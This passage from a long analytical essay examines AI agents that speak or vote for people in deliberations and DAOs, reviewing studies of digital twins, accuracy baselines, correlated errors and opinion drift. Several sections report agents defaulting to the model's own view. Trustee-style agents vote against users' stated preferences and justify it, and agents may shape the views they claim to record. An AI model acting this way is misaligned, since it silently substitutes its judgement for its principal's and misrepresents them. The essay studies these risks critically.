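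That check can catch an opinion that doesn't match the memory, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake in the memory itself. If the agent misunderstood the interview and recorded that Nadia wants a ban, an opinion in favour of a ban will match the memory and look safe. Only Nadia can find that mistake, and few users have ever revised an opinion.

### From augmented democracy to voting agents

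Proposals for software agents that act as political proxies go back at least to 2005, according to Anthis and colleagues. César Hidalgo, who directs the research group Center for Collective Learning, presented the best-known one in a 2018 TED talk, where he suggested combining direct democracy with software agents. He had the idea that January, during a conversation in Santiago about the future of democracy. In The Singju Post's transcript of the talk, he compares such an agent to "a digital Jiminy Cricket", the insect who serves as Pinocchio's conscience.

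In *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo describes a system in which each citizen would have a digital twin that predicts how she would vote on every bill before parliament. The twin would learn from questionnaires, data she chose to share (such as what she reads or buys), and her corrections to its predictions. She would pick the prediction algorithm from an open market and could switch at any time. She would keep her data in her own store so that no single company held everyone's.

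Hidalgo compared the idea to a dial. At one end, every twin would copy the votes of its user's member of Congress, and the result would be identical to the present system. Turning the dial would pass more decisions to the twins. He wanted only unofficial trials with no legal force, partly because he thought the technology was not ready.

Language models soon made a trial possible. In *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* (2024), Gudino, Grandi and Hidalgo used models to predict people's choices among policies from the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The models were more accurate than assuming that people always side with the candidate closest to their politics.

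Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a similar proposal for online organisations in a post on 21 February 2026. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, members vote on spending and rules, with votes usually weighted by how many digital tokens each member holds. Few members can keep up with thousands of decisions, so many hand their votes to a delegate. Buterin complained that these members then have little influence. He proposed that each member have a personal language model that learns from her writing, conversations and stated preferences, and votes on her behalf. When the model is unsure what she would want, it should give her the background and ask her before voting.

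The time this saves depends on how often the agent asks. Suppose an organisation holds 1,000 votes a year and a member needs ten minutes to understand each one. Voting on everything herself would take her about 167 hours. If an agent consulted her on one vote in ten, she would need about 17 hours, and if it consulted her on one in a hundred, less than two. But to ask so rarely, the agent must either guess more often or be very good at identifying when its guesses are safe.

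Buterin also wanted agents to help with confidential matters, such as pay or negotiations, which members cannot discuss openly. A member's model would enter a secure computing environment, read the private material and send out only its judgement, so that no one, including the member, saw the material. The agent would do more than save its user time, because it would decide on evidence she could never examine. It would have to act as a trustee, since she could not tell whether it had judged as she would have. Buterin did not want AI to take over government, an outcome he called "dystopian".

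### The argument in seven premises

Low and colleagues conclude that AI-delegated deliberation eases the trade-off between scale and fidelity by extending participation beyond the limits of human attention. The full argument depends on seven premises.

1. Human attention is the binding limit. More people would have a say if having one took less of their time.
2. An agent can state a person's views accurately and cheaply.
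3. Errors do not accumulate across agents. Mistakes in one direction roughly cancel mistakes in the other.
4. Combining views preserves them, so that a joint statement or vote still reflects what went into it.
5. Influence stays equal, whatever model a person's agent runs on and however she instructs it.
6. People can correct their agents, and do.
7. Being accurately spoken for secures what matters in taking part.

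Low and colleagues don't set out the argument this way, and they doubt several of these claims. The claim that it can be done cheaply is probably the safest. Enríquez and colleagues, who oppose letting AI speak for people, report that the cost of running models of equivalent quality has fallen by roughly a factor of ten each year.

The conclusion is only that the trade-off loosens, so the premises don't all have to be perfectly true. But small failures compound. If the interview captures nine-tenths of what matters to Nadia, and the opinion and the joint statement each keep nine-tenths of what reaches them, the group ends up with about 73% of her view. That is a large gain if the group would otherwise have heard nothing from her.

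The rival argument is that where a premise fails, the group still loses people's views, but in a new way. Before Habermolt, the group lost Nadia's view because she wasn't there. With an agent in her place, it may still lose her view because the model fills gaps in its memory with a conventional opinion, or because the joint statement drops her reason. A neighbour's agent may argue more insistently and pull the result his way. She may not read the email that would have alerted her. In all these cases the record lists her as a participant. Low and colleagues themselves warn that such agents "could quietly distort collective outcomes" while creating the appearance of broad participation.

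The rival argument is easy to overstate, because a loss can shrink as it moves. Showing that agents make mistakes doesn't show that those mistakes do as much harm as citizens going unheard. A failed premise also doesn't always move a loss. If an institution ignored Nadia for some reason other than lack of attention, her agent leaves the original loss in place.

### Whether attention is the binding limit

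Hidalgo's evidence for the first premise is that people had ways to take part but seldom used them. Decide Madrid let residents propose and vote on how to spend public money, €30 million in the latest round when he wrote. In a city of millions, only a few proposals ever received more than a few dozen votes. Chile's *Senador Virtual*, a website where the public answers simple questions about Senate bills, had run for more than a decade, but bills still drew only a few thousand votes. Hidalgo concluded that people lacked time and "cognitive bandwidth", and that adding more votes would spread their attention even thinner.

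Low turnout has other possible causes. Some residents will not have heard of the scheme, and others may have doubted that it would change anything. Madrid's €30 million also comes to only around €10 per resident, which hardly justifies an evening spent reading proposals. This last explanation supports Hidalgo, because someone who won't give up an evening over €10 might still let an agent vote. Doubt that voting matters does not, since an agent won't make the city take the votes more seriously. Anthis and colleagues cite research that more people are willing to deliberate than commentators usually assume, and that dissatisfaction with conventional politics draws them in. Those people may have too few discussions worth joining.

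The people receiving public input have limited attention too. When a government agency invites public comments on a proposed regulation, anyone may write in. Enríquez and colleagues say that agencies struggle to extract meaningful information from huge volumes of comments, which are often duplicates. If personal agents wrote more comments, the problem would get worse unless the agency also used AI to combine them.

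Agents that read one another's opinions face a version of de Jouvenel's problem, since a million agents each reading a million opinions would perform a trillion readings. Anthis and colleagues expect that putting millions of agents into a single discussion would strain computing power and the ability to take account of each contribution. They suggest that agents could work in small committees, with other committees revising the results. The developers of the Habermas Machine have proposed a similar arrangement for people, in which 1,000 residents form 100 tables of ten and the AI looks for agreement at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among those groups. For a million participants in groups of ten, the same method would need 111,111 statements and about 1.1 million readings, which is easily manageable, but each view would pass through six rounds of summary.

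More and better input may still change nothing, because some institutions are unwilling to act on it. An official can read a perfect summary of what residents want and ignore it. Matsusaka found that state legislators usually followed their own ideology when it conflicted with their district's opinion. This finding is consistent with the objection but does not prove it, because the legislators voted before the referendums took place and some may have misjudged their voters. An agent for every voter could have corrected those misjudgements, but it could not have made unwilling legislators follow their voters' opinion.

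It also matters who sets up the consultation. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to design procedures for public participation in generative AI. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams and identified several largely unspoken assumptions that the teams shared. Moats and Ganguly encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. A company that pays for a procedure can improve every technical part of it and still be free to ignore the result.

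Some institutions do listen. In the United States, patients, doctors and transplant officials spent 20 years working out a new formula for allocating donated kidneys. The scholar David Robinson, who wrote a history of the process, concluded that "People were heard." Faster ways of gathering and combining views could make a real difference when an organisation is willing to act on what it learns but needs two decades to learn it.

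Online organisations show both situations. Anyone with tokens can vote, but Fortune (2026) reported that a few large holders, known as "whales", often determine the result. Suppose a whale holds 10% of the tokens and votes, along with members who hold another 5%. The whale then casts two-thirds of the votes. If everyone else had an agent that voted, the whale's share of the votes would fall to 10%, so Buterin's proposal would restore the other members' power. But a whale with 51% of the tokens wins however many agents vote, because the binding limit in that case is the distribution of tokens.

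The first premise therefore holds only for some decisions. It holds best where people can take part and the result counts, but they stay away because each decision is too small or too frequent to be worth their time. Many decisions in housing associations, professional bodies and online communities are probably like this. The premise holds less well for national legislation, where members of parliament learn what voters think from polls, letters and party officials, and have their own reasons to do something else.

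### What to compare an agent with

The same agent can look like an advance or a step backwards, depending on what it replaces. Low and Duys compare it with people being absent from the discussion altogether. They write that they want to help where "the door has stayed shut" because bringing people together cost too much, not to replace anyone already taking part.

On a yes-or-no question, Nadia adds one vote to her side if she attends and none if she stays away. An agent that votes as she would with probability p adds an average of p votes to her side and 1 − p to the other, a net contribution of 2p − 1. At 80% accuracy, that is 0.6 votes. On average, any agent that is right more than half the time is better than staying away. But this assumes that agents make their mistakes independently. If the agents of fifty like-minded neighbours all make the same mistake on a question, the neighbours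 would have done better not to vote.

Silence has other advantages. A committee chair who sees that half the tenants are missing can postpone the vote, but if their agents attend, the minutes show a full meeting. Enríquez and colleagues cite experimental evidence that letting voters pass their votes to other people performs worse than either having everyone vote or letting those who don't want to vote abstain. Participants found it hard to tell who would make a good delegate. Users of AI agents have to make a similar judgement, usually without seeing the agent at work.

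An agent doesn't have to be very accurate to match one person's choices better than an elected member does. In the example based on Matsusaka's figures, a legislator agrees with a random voter 53% of the time and disagrees 47% of the time, a net contribution of only 0.06. But voters also expect a member to question ministers, bargain over amendments and answer for the results at the next election. An agent that predicts Nadia's votes well does none of this, so the case for using it to advise her member is stronger than the case for replacing him with it.

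People are usually less satisfied when an agent represents them than when they take part themselves. Anthis and colleagues had 746 Americans use three methods to help divide AI safety budgets: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to the discussion, and giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single model.

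The study reports that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single model and taking part, based on a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. The same calculation gives about 58% when participants compared all three directly, and 40% for ratings they gave during a process. The experiment did not include the comparison that Low and Duys rely on, because nobody was left out of the decision altogether. Participants also did not deliberate with other people. When the researchers asked them to imagine doing so, they split evenly between that and sending an agent.

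For many users, the alternative to an agent will be occasional attendance. Suppose Nadia goes to one residents' meeting in four, which gives her an average of 0.25 votes per meeting. An agent with 60% accuracy contributes 0.2. If she sends it only to the meetings she would have missed, her average rises to 0.4. But if having an agent leads her to stop going, her average falls to 0.2, and she has less influence than she had without it. A residents' association that tries out agents should therefore check whether users still come to meetings.

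## How accurately an agent speaks for one person

Researchers usually test how faithfully an agent represents a person by having a model predict people's answers and counting the matches. But if 90% of residents want a cleaner park, an agent that simply sides with the majority has a 90% chance of voting as a particular resident would, even if it knows nothing about her. A fair test has to measure how much an agent improves on guessing the majority view.

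### Predicting choices from a few facts

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, reports the results of the Brazilian experiment that he published with Grandi and Hidalgo in 2024. During the 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers used a website to make 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from a list of 67, taken from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six language models, or trained them further, on the choices of half the volunteers. The models then predicted each remaining volunteer's choices from a short description of that person, such as a liberal man of 26 with a master's degree who lives in Rio de Janeiro.

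The best model, Meta's LLaMA-2, predicted volunteers' choices correctly 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 70.4%, and Mistral and Falcon about 69%. The researchers also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing people always pick Lula's proposals and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. They split the choices by the volunteer's politics and the proposal's origin, and the models were more accurate than the rule in 21 of the 24 resulting comparisons across six models. For left-wing volunteers and Lula's proposals, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. When both proposals came from the same candidate, the rule could not make a prediction, and the models were right between 65% and 77% of the time.

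So people's choices do not simply follow party, and a model can pick up some of the difference. It is less clear whether it picks up anything about individuals. A model that has only a short description of a person must give the same answer for everyone who fits it. The model had also trained on other people's choices among the same 67 policies, so it could have learned which ones were popular. If 70% of volunteers prefer clean energy to cheaper medicines, predicting clean energy for everybody is right 70% of the time. Always predicting the more popular policy would be a harder rule to beat than predicting by party. Some models were also inconsistent, and in the worst cases made the same choice less than 70% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals.

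The models were more clearly useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of just 5% of the volunteers explained about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%. This is useful for polling, but it doesn't show whether an agent would vote the way a particular volunteer would.

### What an interview adds

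A personal agent is supposed to draw on more than a description of the person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested in detail how much the extra information helps. They have since rerun their analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their lives and views on society. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

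The researchers gave the model different kinds of information about each person and had it predict 150 of the survey answers. They withheld the answers it was predicting and dropped survey questions that duplicated something in the interview.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
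| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The large gains here came from what people had said about themselves. Predictions based on demographics beat guessing the most common answer by only about one percentage point. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on other participants' answers but described each person only by demographics, much as in the Brazilian experiment, it reached 62.2%.

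An interview can help a model predict a person's answer to a survey question even when the subject never comes up in the interview. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave the model grounds to infer the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

The agents also kept about three-quarters of their gain over demographics when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes. Accuracy fell only to 67.1%. This supports the claim that agents can learn people's views from little interview time, although scattered fragments of a two-hour interview are not quite the same as a 24-minute interview.

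In the economic games, however, the interview and survey answers did not improve the predictions. Participants decided, for instance, how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between predicted and actual choices was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, 0.27 with demographics alone, and 0.28 when the researchers predicted the average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. What people say about themselves may be a poor guide to what they do when they have to give something up. If that is also true of politics, an agent could know which policies Nadia likes and still misjudge what she would give up to get them.

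Park and two co-authors have since founded Simile, a company that builds digital twins, though they designed the study and collected its data before that.

### People's own consistency as a ceiling

The participants in this study gave the same answer two weeks later only 79.5% of the time. Some had probably changed their minds, while others may have misread a question or never had a firm view. An agent that matched 79.5% of Nadia's answers would therefore differ from them about as often as she does herself, and a good part of its mismatches would come from her own inconsistency.

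Researchers often divide an agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency. On that measure the interview and survey answers together achieve 72.8/79.5, or 92%, which sounds close to perfect. But giving everybody the most common answer achieves 75%. It is more informative to ask how much of the distance between the most common answer and the person's own consistency the agent has covered:

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 67%

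Capturing two-thirds of what distinguishes people from the crowd is a real achievement, but the agent still misses the other third.

An agent can also exceed this ceiling by matching a person's answers more often than the person repeats them. Suppose Nadia would support a proposal on eight days out of ten. If a researcher asks her on two separate days, she gives the same answer 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. An agent that always says yes matches her on 80% of days, so it predicts her answer better than her own earlier answer does. The measured ceiling can also be too high, because people who remember their earlier answers may repeat them and appear more consistent than they are.

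### Questions far from the interview

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or attitudes to companies that use algorithms to hire staff. They scored each twin by dividing the gap between its answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

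The twins averaged 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 with only demographic facts and 0.734 with no information about the person, while random answers scored 0.629. The hundreds of extra answers added 0.002 to the score, too little to distinguish from chance. An earlier study of twins built from the same data reported 72% accuracy, or 88% of people's own consistency, but did not compare them with twins based on demographics.

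The extra answers did help the model tell people apart. Across participants, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was about 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking and spacing. Peng and colleagues explain how the correlation can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while the full twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but the twins put the two people in the right order. That helps a researcher who wants to know which of them feels less in control, but the two people would be no better represented, since each twin still gives the wrong answer.

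Correlations were lower still for political questions. Trying other models and settings raised the overall average only to 0.23.

The two studies used different models, questions and scoring methods, so no single cause can explain the whole difference. But how closely the information related to the questions probably mattered. Park and colleagues predicted answers about politics, religion and family from a long conversation about people's lives and from other answers to the same survey. Peng and colleagues asked a model to use personality tests to predict responses to situations that participants had never seen. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would be of little use for predicting someone's exercise habits.

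Agents that take part in many decisions face this problem constantly, as Habermolt's agents do when they write opinions from memory. Low and colleagues expected agents with longer notes about their users to write more distinctive opinions, but found no sign that they did. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because the researchers did not ask users whether the opinions were right. Still, it suggests that the length of the notes matters less than whether they cover the question.

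Agents also predict some people better than others. The Brazilian models were more accurate for liberals and university graduates, even after the researchers balanced the number of people from each group in the training data. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. Better information seems to narrow these gaps. In Park and colleagues' study, the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups was 7.9 percentage points when agents used demographics and 5.2 when they used interviews and survey answers. The groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently they answered, so the remaining gap may come more from people's consistency than from the model.

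### Thirty students and their agents

Unlike these participants, thirty undergraduates at Stanford's business school tried to teach an agent to vote for them. Their instructor, with Madeleine Mayhew and Piper Fleming, described the experiment in *Training AI to Govern for Us* (2026). A week before the class, the students voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing how their votes would be used. In class, each student talked to an agent about how they would vote and why. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and its instructions included a record of the student's answers. It then voted on the same ten proposals.

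On average, the agents matched 62% of the students' votes, though two agents matched all ten. A coin toss would match 50%, but that baseline may be too easy, because an agent could do well by voting with the majority if most of the class agreed about a proposal.

One of the two students began with a paragraph on the issues she cared about, including labour, gender and inequality. After about twenty questions, she noticed that the agent kept returning to subjects her paragraph had covered. She told it to ask ten quick questions that were likely to be hard for her and controversial, and it moved on to gun control and healthcare. The other student answered only a few questions about specific votes, then had the agent ask about his values more broadly and challenge his replies. The agent occasionally summarised what it had learned, and he corrected or confirmed the summary.

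Both methods sound sensible because they push the agent towards what it does not yet know, which is where the twins in the larger studies did badly. *Training AI to Govern for Us* calculates that agents flipping coins would have produced two perfect scores about once in 4,600 attempts, though for thirty agents the figure is nearer one in 2,500. But the agents were more accurate than coin flips. If every agent had a 62% chance of matching each vote, at least two would get perfect scores in about one class in 38. If ten students had predictable views and their agents were right 80% of the time, while the other twenty agents were right 53% of the time, the average would still be 62%, but about 31% of classes would contain two or more perfect scores, whatever methods the students used.

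The experiment can't rule this out, because the students chose their own methods and the instructors singled out these two after seeing the results. A student with clear, consistent principles may be both easier to predict and more inclined to enjoy a debate about them. To find out whether the method matters, the instructors would have to assign methods at random. Detecting an improvement from 62% to 72% with reasonable confidence would take about 35 students per method, each voting on ten proposals, and more if some students' agents make many more mistakes than others. The instructors say they need to repeat the test.

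### Speaking in a discussion

Agents that deliberate must also speak, and a vote count doesn't show whether they give the user's reasons. Jarrett and colleagues came closest to testing this. They used records of 1,662 discussions in which groups of three to five British participants wrote opinions, read an AI mediator's draft of a group statement, and criticised the draft before the mediator revised it. They fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write the criticisms, then tested them on 462 people and on questions that were not in the training data.

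In one discussion, a participant supported a tax on great wealth but warned that the rich would leave the country if it was too severe. The smaller model, writing for him, said that he agreed with the draft and that it captured the nuances well. The larger model also wrote that he agreed, but included his warning. A yes-or-no vote would treat the two replies as equally faithful, even though only the larger model's reply gave the mediator a reason to change the draft.

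The main test was whether the revised statement came out the same. Replacing one participant made little difference, as measured by an automated judge, so Jarrett and colleagues also replaced the whole group. The quality of the model then mattered more, and the larger fine-tuned model did best. A separate model estimated how much each participant would agree with the result. The estimates were about the same with fine-tuned representatives as when people had written their own criticisms, but clearly worse with models that lacked that training. Again, representatives given the participant's opinions and criticisms on other questions did much better than those given only demographics.

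These results are encouraging, but the task was fairly easy. The model always had the participant's written opinion on the question and only had to predict her reaction to a draft. An agent that joins a discussion using what it remembers about a person also has to work out her opinion. Jarrett and colleagues used models rather than participants to judge the results, and they intended their representatives to simulate decisions, not to replace people in real ones.

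### People with no settled view

All these tests assume that a person has an answer for the agent to match. The Stanford instructors found that on many issues they and their students "were not sure what we thought". When people are unsure, the interview partly creates the view it records.

The parent in Low and Duys's example leans towards a social media ban when the agent asks about mental health and against it when the agent asks about the state's role. Her two concerns conflict, and she has never had to weigh them against each other, so whichever one the agent mentions counts for more. The agent then writes "supports a ban" or "opposes a ban" in its memory, and may rely on that note in other deliberations for months.

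Asking her the same question again may not reveal the problem. Suppose she supports the ban 80% of the time after the question about mental health and 30% of the time after the question about the state. If the agent begins with mental health and a researcher later repeats that question, her two answers agree 68% of the time. If the researcher asks about the state instead, the answers agree 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38% of the time. A person's consistency therefore depends on the wording, and a study that asks the same questions twice will overestimate how settled people's views are.

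An agent could score well by influencing its user. If it talks the parent into supporting a ban and a researcher then asks what she thinks, the agent's record will match her answer. The Stanford test avoided this by collecting the students' votes before they met their agents. But if a student had changed his mind during a good argument with his agent, the agent's report of his new opinion would have counted as an error. In a better design, researchers would ask people for their views before and after the interview, and vary the framing at random, to see how much the interview had changed those views.

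It would be hard to limit agents to recording views, because few conversations about politics record views without also shaping them. One Stanford student let the agent choose ten questions, then asked how it would vote on questions he had not yet answered. It replied that he did not want to restrict anything and cared mainly about transparency. He had never put it that way, but recognised it as right. A friend might have helped him in the same way. At other times, the instructors write, it felt as if they were letting the model do their thinking for them. An observer would find it hard to tell whether a person has recognised her own principle in the agent's words or accepted a plausible suggestion.

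The agent could at least raise both concerns before recording an answer, as the balanced briefings for a mini-public do. It might then record that the parent worries about mental health, distrusts state control and has not decided between them. That is more faithful to her views than recording either support or opposition, though it doesn't settle how the agent should vote. The agent could ask her when a vote comes up, or abstain. Low and Duys want agents to become better at distinguishing a real basis for speaking from a guess. Storing only "supports a ban" makes this harder, because the agent could later mistake that entry for a real basis.

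### Copying preferences or judging interests

An agent could also choose what it judges best for the parent, as a trustee would. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested language models in this role. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. Four models then voted on behalf of each person on contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and on five subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food.

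As delegates, the models simply predicted how the person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well off the person would be after a yes and after a no, on a scale from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. Fulay and colleagues added up the estimates for each option as

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

where u₀ is the estimate for the first five years, u₅ the estimate for the last five, and α, between 0 and 1, says how much the future counts. The trustee votes for the option with the higher total. Suppose a model thinks a fuel tax would leave a commuter at 40 in the first period, then at 50, 60, 70, 70 and 70, and that without the tax she would be at 60, 55, 50, 50, 50 and 50. With α at 0.3, the totals are 63 for the tax and 83 against it, so the trustee votes no. With α at 1, they are 360 and 315, and it votes yes. The researchers also tried a simpler version with one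 short-term and one long-term estimate, and averaged the results.

Giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards the model's default, meaning the position it took when the researchers asked for its own view without describing a voter. On contested policies, Claude Sonnet's votes agreed with its default 57% of the time as a delegate and 72% as a long-term trustee. For GPT-4o the figures were 63% and 83%. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The change was very uneven across voters:

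| Imaginary voters | Agreement with the model's default as delegate | Agreement as long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Where experts agree, the trustees usually voted with them more often than the delegates did. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republicans' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. GPT-4o mini was an exception, largely because its votes on tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording.

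Fulay and colleagues describe a trade-off in which trustees make better-informed decisions where the evidence is clear and more biased ones where it is not. Their results fit a simpler explanation equally well. Every model's default answer agreed with the experts on all five subjects, so a trustee that simply gave that answer would also have appeared better informed. To test whether trustees do more than repeat the default, researchers would need questions on which a model's default is wrong. They would also need to replace the imaginary voters with real ones, who could say whether the delegate described them correctly and whether they accept the trustee's reasons.

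An agent can also end up in one of the two roles without anyone having decided which it should take. An agent instructed to act in its user's "best interests" has some licence to be a trustee, and so does one that must vote on a question its user has never considered. A conservative user who wanted a delegate might then find her agent voting for policies she opposes and explaining, with apparent sincerity, why they would be good for her.

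## What happens to errors when many agents speak at once

The third premise of the argument for agents is that their mistakes cancel out. If they do, a group can reach the right decision even when many of its agents misreport their users.

Suppose a city asks residents what share of its transport budget should go to buses, and each resident's agent reports a figure. The typical agent is 20 percentage points off, and is as likely to be too high as too low. If the agents' mistakes are unrelated, the average of 100 reports is typically off by 2 points, and the average of a million by only 0.02.

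Mistakes are related when something pushes many agents the same way, such as a model that tends to favour public transport. Let s be the typical size of one agent's error (its standard deviation) and r the correlation between any two agents' errors, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. To find the variance of the average of n agents, multiply every agent's error by every agent's error, add up the products and divide by n². In n of the products an agent's error multiplies itself, which gives s² on average. The other n(n − 1) products pair two different agents and give rs² on average. So

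variance = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The typical error of the average is the square root of this. Adding agents shrinks (1 − r)/n towards zero but leaves r untouched. With s at 20 points, the typical errors are:

| Number of agents | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 11.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
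| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |

When agents' errors have a correlation of 0.1, a million agents together are no more accurate than ten independent ones. A correlation this small is easy to miss. It can arise if each agent's error combines a shared part of about 6 points with an individual part of about 19, and someone checking agents one at a time would see mostly the individual part. Tests of how accurately an agent speaks for one person measure the size of its errors, s, but not their correlation with other agents' errors, r.

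### Signs of a shared lean

On Habermolt, opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those written after an interview (a similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649). Agents that users run outside the platform can use other models, but Low and colleagues found a similarity of 0.747 among their opinions. If the similarity came from the one model behind Habermolt's own agents, a wider mix of models should have reduced it.

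In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents had what Low and colleagues call a substantial memory of their user, though the threshold for that was only 200 characters, or about two sentences. Longer notes did not help, as they were weakly correlated with greater similarity to the other opinions (+0.15).

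These figures have other possible explanations. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people who complete an interview on a topic probably have more distinctive views about it. Habermolt instructs its agents to state a clear position in the first sentence and never to hedge, which might produce similar openings whatever the users think. Low and colleagues presume that the outside agents run on a range of models, but they did not check. Similarity also doesn't prove error, because all 54 opinions could be accurate if the users agreed with one another.

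Researchers have to compare agents' answers with what people think to detect a shared error. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They gave a model 640 fictional Korean profiles, each with a sex, age, education, region and life story, and had it answer eight policy questions from national surveys by choosing between two options. If the mistakes had been unrelated and equally likely in either direction, the share choosing each option would typically have been within about 2 percentage points of the survey result. The average gap was 31 points. For example, all the simulated Koreans preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental leave payments, while 61% of survey respondents did.

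The simulated people also differed too little from one another. When Jang and colleagues used the original questionnaires, two simulated people of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same pair of answers about 46% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents who shared those characteristics.

A personal agent that has interviewed its user should do better than a model working from a fictional profile. But these results probably show what a model falls back on when its notes do not cover the question, which often happens when an agent writes from memory.

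### Mixing models

If different models lean in different directions, a city could reduce the shared error by running its agents on several of them. Another of Jang and colleagues' experiments shows when this might work. In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens took part in a deliberative poll on whether to resume construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each of six models, the researchers built 498 agents from the age, sex, province, occupation and party in real respondents' survey records. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated for three rounds in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

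| Stage | Real panel | Range across six models | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0 | 28.7–89.0 | 54.8 |
| After reading the arguments | 59.3 | 34.0–63.3 | 45.5 |
| After the debate | 59.2 | 30.6–49.1 | 41.5 |

At the start the models disagreed widely, but their average was only about 2 points from the panel's figure. That may be luck, though it is what one would hope for if the models' leanings were unrelated. After the debate, all six had a majority for halting construction, and their average was 18 points below the panel's figure. Mixing models no longer helped much, because they all leaned the same way. Yet when the researchers asked each model directly, it correctly identified that the real panel had recommended resuming construction.

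### Drift during discussion

Most of the movement did not depend on the agents persuading one another. Jang and colleagues reran the nuclear debate with agents that could see only their own earlier statements, and for every model the final result was within 9 points of the result with debate. The researchers also gave each agent an argument against its position and varied the label identifying the source. When the label was the agent's own previous turn, between 81% and 93% of agents changed sides. Agents were less likely to change when the label was another participant than when there was no label. An agent's own text therefore seems to influence it more than other agents' arguments do.

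*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of agents usually converged on a particular point for each topic, often after a single round. In many cases, that point was close to the opinion the model gave when it had not been assigned one. This kind of drift can turn unrelated errors into a shared one. If half of a city supports a measure and discussion moves the agents' average a fifth of the way towards a convergence point of 90%, the agents will report 58% support, however many of them there are.

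Jang and colleagues raised the six models' average from 41.5% to 51.0% by telling each agent its respondent's real initial answer and restating it during the debate. The average was still 8 points below the panel's final figure. Platforms could easily take the same precaution with a view that a user has stated in an interview, though it may not work equally well for every model.

Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, assigned firm positions on electric-car subsidies to groups of ten agents, with one model per group. Without discussion, agents from all five models tested this way stayed on their assigned side through 20 rounds of questions. With discussion, only 60% of Claude Opus 5 agents did. GPT-4.1 agents remained in two opposing camps, and those in favour of subsidies became more extreme. The researchers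 caution that agents in the no-discussion comparison neither read nor wrote statements. The result is therefore compatible with Jang and colleagues' finding that agents' own writing can shift their positions.

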